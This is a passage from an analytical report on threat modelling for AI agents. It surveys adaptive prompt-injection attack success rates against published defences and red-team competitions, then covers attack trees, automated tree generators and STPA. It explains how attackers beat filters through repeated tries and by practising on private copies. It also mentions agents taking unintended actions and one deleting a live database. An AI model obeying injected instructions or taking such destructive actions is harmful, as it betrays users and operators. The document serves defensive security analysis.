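The remaining defences did no better. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. The rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the attacks on StruQ and Data Sentinel worked in every case the researchers tested.

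Keeping the details of the MELON defence secret made attacks less successful, but most still worked. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program knew nothing about MELON, and 95% when it knew exactly how MELON worked.

These attackers could try hundreds of times and use the filters' confidence scores to see how close they were. A stranger emailing a company may not have these advantages, but I wouldn't rely too heavily on that as a defence, because an attacker can often buy or download the same filter and practise on it in private.

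People did better than the search program. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and they report that competitors beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual succeeded in 75%.

Yet most individual submissions failed. On one office task protected by MELON, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. The competition therefore supports both a 100% chance that somebody gets in and about a 2% chance that a typical attempt succeeds. The 100% figure should matter more to a company with something worth stealing.

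Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because these fix the plan in advance, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This is the study's most important point for a cut-set analysis. An attacker can defeat a control that judges text by rewriting the text, but rewriting doesn't help against a control that removes the path from the text to the action. The researchers add that CaMeL-like systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

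Willison took the results as a strong argument for the Rule of Two, and doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon. Models have improved a lot since then, so the exact percentages are out of date.

### Competitions and newer models

The security company Gray Swan now runs regular public competitions in prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, across 41 scenarios where agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with at least some succeeding against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

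In 34 of the scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to pass a check that always required hiding the attack from the user. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed would presumably have succeeded more often. But competitors could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because the rates average over everyone who took part and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker could succeed much more than 0.5% of the time.

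Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. If the models had had only a few weaknesses, competitors should have started to run out of weaknesses to exploit, but they didn't.

Gray Swan has held several more rounds in 2026, the latest in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November. The report also announces a three-week public bounty for injections against agents in the software that customers use. It calls this the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Testing finished products matters because a model's score is weak evidence about the filters and permissions around it.

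AI companies' own figures have improved too. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections. It resisted 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as web pages, so about one in 35 worked (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

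Low scores still depend on which attacks the test includes. PromptArmor says its FrontierBreach benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security vendor, PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but if it is right, different attacks succeeded against a model that had resisted every other known benchmark.

### Why a fixed probability fails

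An analyst who wants a probability for the leaf "the hidden instruction takes control of the agent" can find several in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%.

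None of these is the leaf's probability. To set it, the analyst would have to specify which interface the agent uses and how many attempts the attacker will make, but the attacker decides the number of attempts.

The usual formula for repeated attempts doesn't solve the problem. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts and 99.7% after 30:

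1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ = 0.79

The real attacks took 200 attempts to get that far. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so a failed attempt was a sign that the next would fail too. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show the same pattern. Its 3.1% rate for single attempts would imply 38% after 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 20%.

Learning has the opposite effect. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, their program did badly at first, then found a few partly successful attacks and improved rapidly. An analyst who measured p during the early attempts and calculated E/p would have greatly overestimated the attacker's costs. The calculated ceiling on the attacker's profit would then be too low, but the main attraction of the Estonian models is that the real profit is not supposed to exceed their ceilings.

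Successes at different leaves are also linked between agents, as well as within one agent, as in the Email-Bot attack. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. So a company that replaces one model with two that check each other can't simply multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail. But the overlap is far from complete. The researchers published 95 attacks that beat the open model Qwen and didn't work on any of the closed models.

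Finally, attackers switch routes when one is blocked. Suppose a company's records show that 90% of attempted thefts go out by email. Blocking email will prevent very little if a web address works nearly as well, because those attackers used email for its ease and most of them will switch. The 90% figure reflects attackers' preferences under the old defences. Any rule that averages over routes or goes by the majority of them, like the majority rule in the healthcare study, is flawed for a similar reason.

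### A filter that stops 95% of attempts

Removing a leaf from the tree means that no attack can use it, however often the attacker tries, so a filter that blocks 95% of attempts does not remove one. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 59. The attacker may not need to try the same target twice, since one email to each of 10,000 assistants protected by the same filter would get through to about 500 of them.

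The 95% could also mean that the filter always catches the same 95% of the attacks in a test collection and always misses the other 5%. That would be worse, because an attacker who finds one of the missed attacks by practising on a copy of the filter can then use it every time.

Either way, every minimal attack set that contained the leaf before the filter was added still contains it. The filter makes the leaf harder to achieve, and an analysis should record it as a change in difficulty. Email-Bot without outbound action belongs in a different category from Email-Bot with a filter on its incoming mail, even if both score 0% on the same benchmark.

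Defenders can reasonably reply that raising the attacker's costs is often enough, even if some attacks still succeed. The Estonian models define security as making attacks unprofitable. The insurer's agent paid €4,800 on a fraudulent claim. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker €50, mostly for a false identity, and always works when there is no filter.

| Protection | Average cost of a successful attack | Worthwhile for €4,800? |
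|---|---|---|
| No filter | €50 | Yes |
| One filter that stops 95% | €1,000 | Yes |
| Two such filters that fail independently | €20,000 | No |
| Two such filters that miss the same attacks | €1,000 | Yes |

The second filter is decisive if it fails independently of the first, and useless otherwise. Two filters trained on similar collections of known attacks are probably closer to the last row. Combining a filter with a limit on payouts to new accounts is more promising, because wording that fools the filter has no effect on the limit.

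Each rejected claim also gives the insurer a chance to notice the attacker, close the account and look for similar claims. Competitors on Gray Swan's platform didn't face this risk, and an attacker who practises on a private copy of the defence avoids most of it. Detection therefore helps most when the defence includes something the attacker can't reproduce.

Layers of defense have shown modest benefits in tests. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before the first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, excluding scenarios where the attack never worked. But 46 automated attempts still take little effort, and with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The researchers also found that combining several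 filters didn't stop their attacks. They still consider filters "useful—but limited" because they block some of the less sophisticated attackers.

How much defenders can rely on raising an attack's cost depends on the harm. Making an attack 20 times more expensive may well protect a €4,800 payout. It offers much less protection for a hospital's records or a live database, where the potential gain is larger and the attacker may not care about money.

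### A step that isn't in the tree

The thief in the Estonian example has two minimal attack sets. Both include breaking into the system and installing the keylogger, so a company that makes keyloggers impossible has blocked every attack in the tree. But if an employee keeps an unencrypted copy of the secrets on a laptop, stealing the laptop becomes a new minimal attack set with one member, and the company's blocking set doesn't stop it.

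A new attack option leaves the old cut sets sufficient for an attack, unless someone has blocked them. But it invalidates every claim that nothing else will work. The blocking set no longer stops every attack, and the limit on the attacker's profit no longer holds, however generous the model was about retries. Buldas and Lenin state that their method relies on an analyst who can build a tree that captures all feasible attacks. Even a complete tree may become incomplete, because an attacker can create a new step, for instance by persuading a user to connect a malicious tool.

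## How can anyone know that a tree has left nothing out?

A minimal attack set is minimal only for the tree an analyst has drawn, and the effect of a mistake in that tree depends on the gate where it occurs.

| Mistake | Effect on the minimal attack sets | How the deployment looks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an alternative under an OR gate | A real attack is missing | Too safe |
| Leaving out a necessary step under an AND gate | A listed set isn't enough for an attack | Too dangerous |
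| Adding an unnecessary step under an AND gate | A listed set includes a step the attacker can skip | Too safe |

The healthcare assistant's tree had an unnecessary step, because it required a foothold before any prompt injection.

People are more likely to catch a mistake that makes a deployment look too dangerous than one that makes it look too safe. If a tree includes an attack that doesn't work, someone will notice when they try to confirm it or object to paying for a defence against it. Reviewers have nothing to check when an attack is missing, so the mistakes left after a review are likely to be ones that make the deployment look safer than it is. Capability hypergraphs have the same weakness when a rule is missing.

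### Shostack's criticisms

In *Threat Modeling*, a textbook for software developers, Shostack (2014) teaches attack trees but warns that they are very hard to create. His main criticism is that an analyst can't tell when a tree is finished, because nobody knows how many branches a node should have. He imagines a safe whose designers never considered that someone might pour liquid nitrogen on the metal and hit it with a hammer. Drawing a tree would prompt them to ask how a burglar could open the safe without the combination, but they might still not think of liquid nitrogen.

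Schneier's tree for the safe has no leaf for freezing the metal. Adding one would raise the number of minimal attack sets from eight to nine, and neither of the two minimal blocking sets would still stop the burglar. Treating freezing as a way to "cut the safe open" would bring it under an existing leaf but leave the safe vulnerable, because a door that resists cutting tools may still shatter when it is very cold. A broad leaf covers more attacks but gives the defender less idea of what to prevent. Shostack reprints a tree of corporate fraud that has several boxes labelled "Other". A branch with such a box leaves out no fraud, but the box doesn't identify anything specific for a company to block.

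Shostack also objects that it is hard to decide where a tree should stop. For example, an attacker might rapidly cool a computer's memory and remove it from the machine. A word processor's developers may consider this the operating system's problem, while the operating system's developers consider it the hardware's, so both leave it out. Agents raise the same problem because they often depend on another team's systems. The Cline attack went through a sorting agent and a separate release process, and a tree limited to either would have missed it.

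Shostack's remaining criticism is that people use AND, OR and sequence inconsistently, which makes an unfamiliar tree slow to read. Formal definitions such as Mauw and Oostdijk's solve this for analysts who follow them. Shostack's solution is to use only OR gates, but that is unsuitable for finding dangerous combinations, because every minimal attack set is then a single leaf and any combination has to be hidden inside a leaf's label.

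### Gaps that a tree makes easy to find

Defenders of attack trees can reply that nobody should expect the first draft to be complete. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports that Schneier advises analysts to work from the top down, revise the tree over time and show it to colleagues. A colleague who thinks of liquid nitrogen can add it directly under "open the safe" without changing the rest of the tree, and a program can then recalculate the minimal cut sets.

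Shostack also uses this structure when he recommends going through the nodes one at a time and asking whether there is another way each could happen. He advises marking attacks that have been ruled out instead of deleting them, so that later readers know somebody considered them.

Shostack shows how useful this can be in his review of a diagram of threats to SSL, a method of encrypting web traffic. The security specialist Ivan Ristić had drawn many branches for server configuration but none for client configuration. The diagram also had a heading for secure implementation on the client side but not on the server side. Ristić may have had good reasons for either choice, but Shostack could see from the diagram what to ask about.

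Checking every node works best for finding gaps next to something the analyst has already drawn, and it helps much less when a whole root is missing. In the healthcare trees, it wouldn't have led anyone to add the missing root for the model's own wrong diagnoses.

Colleagues may also be better at spotting omissions than at drawing a tree together. Shostack describes a team that collected a very large set of threats to American elections through reading, brainstorming and its own research. The team tried and failed to sort these threats into trees as a group, so individual members did it instead.

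### Do people draw good trees?

Most experiments have tested whether people can understand and draw attack trees, which is easier than finding every attack. Schiele and Gadyatskaya studied 102 students at Leiden University, 53 with a strong background in computer science and 49 with very little. After a 90-minute lecture, the students could take a quiz and complete several drawing tasks.

In one task, students tried to reconstruct an attack tree from a written description of it. Of the 89 trees they submitted, 57 (64%) matched the original on seven measures, such as the number of attack nodes and the number of AND gates. Trees can match on all seven and still differ in content, so the share that was exactly right may be lower.

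In the quiz, both groups answered about 90% of the root-node questions correctly. The computer scientists answered 70% of the leaf-node questions correctly, and the other students only 40%. Errors on leaf nodes are a serious weakness for this kind of analysis, because a minimal attack set consists entirely of leaves.

The students also drew trees for scenarios they chose themselves. Schiele and Gadyatskaya gave 58 of 87 trees their best rating for completeness and five their worst. But the students had all chosen different scenarios, so there was no standard list of attacks to check the trees against. The rating shows that an experienced reader didn't notice much missing.

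*Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) compared attack–defence trees with two other kinds of diagram. In the study, 38 students with limited technical backgrounds drew diagrams from news articles about attacks on Revolut, 23andMe and Dropbox. All three kinds of diagram were about equally good for analysis and communication, so the choice of notation probably matters little. However, journalists had already worked out what happened in these attacks, and the students only had to draw it.

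Other experiments reviewed by Schiele and Gadyatskaya give more direct evidence on completeness. People using attack trees did better than people using misuse cases, which describe ways to abuse a system. But people using STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, or LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats, missed many threats, though most of those they identified were correct. LINDDUN includes a catalogue of ready-made threat trees, so starting from a good tree doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find everything.

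A correct but incomplete list of threats is still valuable for many purposes, because every item on it is worth fixing, but it is much less useful for declaring a deployment safe.

### ThreatForest

Language models can draw far more branches than a person has time to draw. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that builds attack trees from an application's source code. One agent reads the code, another lists threats, and further agents draw the trees in parallel. The system then matches each attack step to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and suggests a defence.

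In tests on seven sample applications, ThreatForest produced an average of about 240 attack steps per application, while a single request to the same language model produced 87. ThreatForest cost $7.78 and took about nine minutes per application, compared with $1.33 and seven minutes for the single request.

Three language models rated the results, and a fourth could lower their scores but not raise them. ThreatForest's trees scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good, while the trees from the single request scored 0.59. The study's design includes a review by human experts, but the published scores don't depend on it.

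Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may share blind spots with the model that drew the trees. This is especially worrying for completeness, because a model that leaves out an attack when drawing a tree may also miss the omission when grading one. A judge from another model family gave similar scores on a small sample, but it could have missed the same attacks.

Some of the results also raise doubts about how thoroughly ThreatForest searches. It listed exactly 12 threats for every application, from car manufacturing to travel booking, which looks more like a target than the result of an exhaustive search. For a chatbot, it produced only nine trees, so at least three of the 12 threats apparently had no tree.

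ThreatForest's reported coverage of 98% is also weaker evidence of completeness than it sounds. It measures coverage of the 14 broad attack stages in ATT&CK, not of the possible attacks on an application. ThreatForest calculates the figure from the techniques it has matched to attack steps, and the raters rejected 71% of those matches.

ThreatForest's parallel agents also cannot reason about one another's threats. In an example from Leo and colleagues, a compromised account role lets an attacker both steal data and gain more privileges. ThreatForest models the compromise twice instead of connecting the two outcomes. MATRA's separate trees have a similar problem.

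### DefenseWeaver

The evidence for DefenseWeaver, which draws attack trees for car components, is stronger because researchers tried the attacks on real cars. Yang, Zhang and colleagues presented it at a security conference in February 2026, in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*. A user describes the component's hardware, software and connections, then specifies the attacker's starting point and goal. Language models draw a small tree for each part of the route between them, combine the trees and estimate how feasible each attack is.

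In four projects with car manufacturers, penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a real system, confirmed 11 attack paths. The manufacturers and suppliers then fixed the flaws. In two of the cars, attacks passed through the same kinds of components, but one car had outdated software and the other had an exposed debugging port. DefenseWeaver found different attacks for each car. Human experts treated the cars too similarly and missed the debugging port.

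The researchers also compared DefenseWeaver with seven experts, who drew their own trees for six systems. At least four weeks later, the experts rated DefenseWeaver's trees and each other's without knowing that a language model was involved. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
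| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |

DefenseWeaver did much better on novelty, detail and fit, but the experts didn't rate completeness. The penetration tests didn't measure it either. They showed that 11 attacks were real, but the researchers tested attacks that DefenseWeaver had rated at least moderately feasible, so they could easily have missed one that it had underrated or left out. DefenseWeaver also doesn't draw a tree for an attacker's goal unless a user supplies that goal.

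The closest thing to a test of completeness ran DefenseWeaver on a drone and a ship's navigation system. It reproduced all four attacks that earlier studies had reported, two on each system. Four attacks is a very small sample, and GPT-4, the underlying model, may have been trained on some of those studies. The paper contradicts itself about whether DefenseWeaver found any other attacks on the two systems.

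Yang and colleagues consider seven experts enough because the seventh expert's trees added nothing to those of the first six. The same test does not show that a tree is complete, because experts had stopped adding new attacks while still missing the debugging port. People with similar training may run out of ideas while many attacks remain to be found.

Even a professionally maintained attack database can have large gaps. *SynAT* (2026) generates attack trees from online discussions, and security analysts reviewed 121 of them. They rejected 13 because Huawei's security database already contained the attacks, and six because they were hard to understand. If the other 102 were new to the database, it was missing about 100 attacks that people had already discussed online.

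An automatic tree generator may also be open to attack. ThreatForest reads source code, which can contain text from outsiders, and an instruction hidden there might make it leave out a branch. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), an analysis of hazards in AI tools for safety work, lists a tampered system description that steers the results as one hazard. Yang and colleagues say DefenseWeaver has defences against prompt injection.

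### Checking a tree against a catalogue

An analyst can look for missing branches by comparing a tree with a catalogue of known threats. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for agents, which includes hijacked goals, misuse of tools, poisoned memory, failures that spread from one agent to another, and rogue agents. In his guide *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) recommends labelling each node of an attack tree with the matching OWASP risk.

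If a tree has no node for one of the ten risks, the analyst should find out why. But having a node for a risk is very weak evidence that the tree is complete. The OpenClaw study found four ways to send data out, and an analyst might reasonably label them all as tool misuse. A tree with only one of the four would then still have a node for tool misuse.

In May 2026, OWASP published a guide linking its ten risks to AIUC-1, an agent certification standard with about 50 requirements. According to Schneider, OWASP warns that the guide identifies "relevance, not sufficiency" and points out eight gaps in the standard. He advises developers who have a control that covers one of those gaps to keep it and cite the attack tree as the reason. Developers can therefore use a tree to find omissions in a catalogue, as well as the reverse.

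Catalogues also lag behind attackers. Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, reports that ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, got its first 14 agent-specific entries in October 2025. These included stealing data through an agent's tools. The details of EchoLeak had been public since June, and Willison's list of similar cases goes back to 2023.

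For each technique, ATLAS now marks whether researchers have only shown that it is feasible, testers have demonstrated it, or attackers have used it in real incidents. These labels help a defender prioritize known attacks, but they don't cover attacks missing from the catalogue.

### Testing one node at a time

Schneider also proposes testing the controls in an attack tree individually, with what he calls micro attack simulations. A tester gets direct access to one control, skips the earlier steps of the attack and checks whether the control works. The tree helps the tester choose which controls to test first, such as one that several attacks have to pass, one that has no backup, or two that are supposed to back each other up.

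His example is an email assistant with five controls between a malicious email and the theft of data. He would test three of them:

- The filter that checks how trustworthy retrieved content is, because several kinds of attack have to pass it.
- The classifier that detects when the agent has abandoned its task, because it works only some of the time.
- The combination of permitted recipients and human approval, because each is supposed to catch what the other misses.

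Suppose a tester finds that the classifier misses 15% of attacks and that the approval screen shows the action but not the reason for it. The tester records both results in the tree, which may now show a workable attack despite the five controls. Schneider recommends marking how much evidence supports each control, from "assumed" to "regression-tested", meaning the control has passed tests on several versions of the system.

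This is clearly better than MATRA's method of assigning a score by judgement. Schneider also avoids some common mistakes with test results by warning against multiplying the controls' failure rates and recommending that people check a sample of any automatic scoring.

For a control whose failure would do little damage, he considers 30 to 50 attempts enough for a rough estimate. Even if a filter stopped all 50, its true failure rate could be nearly 6%, because a filter that bad would still have about a 5% chance of stopping them all.

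Micro simulations can show that a control in the tree doesn't work, but they are less likely to reveal that a branch is missing. Email-Bot's list of permitted recipients could pass every test while data leaked through a web address missing from the tree. Schneider still recommends testing the most dangerous attacks from beginning to end, because separate tests can't show how the steps work together. Testers are more likely to find a missing branch if they can choose their own route instead of following one from the tree.

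### Starting from losses instead of attacks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields, doesn't begin with an attacker. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes its four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive.
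3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, stopped too soon or continued too long.
4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe control actions.

An attack is one possible cause in the last step, along with a software fault, a misunderstanding or a model's mistake. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted version of STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, accidentally revealing the reason.

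An analyst looking for outside attackers would miss this leak. Doshi and colleagues begin with everyone the agent affects and ask what each person values. The user values privacy, so revealing private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value timely information, so not telling them about the change is a loss too. From these losses, the researchers derive two requirements:

- An email must not include information that is private from its recipient, unless the user authorises it.
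- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify everyone else attending.

The second requirement is hard to express as a minimal unsafe capability set. Removing the agent's ability to send email would prevent the leak, but then nobody would learn that the meeting had moved. The agent would cause this harm because it lacked a capability, but the minimal set method assumes that adding a capability never makes an unsafe deployment safe.

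Doshi and colleagues translated the requirements into rules about data flows and the order of tool calls. They modeled the agent mathematically and used a program called Alloy to check every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model had no rules, but found none once they added the rules. The agent could still move a meeting and notify people under the rules.

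This is a strong result for the model, but a real agent might do something the model leaves out. The result also depends on labels that correctly identify private data. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a working agent.

STPA is well suited to harm that doesn't require an attacker. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. An attack tree that covered only outside attackers would not have included these actions.

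A full analysis takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only five components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to a loss. These numbers are still far smaller than the number of possible combinations of 20 tools, because STPA considers the actions one at a time.

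Combinations re-enter the analysis when the analyst describes the context in which an action is unsafe. Sending an email is usually harmless, but not after the agent has read about a private medical appointment. STPA prompts the analyst to ask when sending an email could be dangerous, but the analyst still has to think of the appointment. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that identifying unsafe control actions depends heavily on the analyst's expertise.

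An incomplete control structure would make an analyst miss dangers, just as an incomplete attack tree would. An analyst who examined every action that PocketOS's developers meant their agent to take would still have missed the deletion of the live database.
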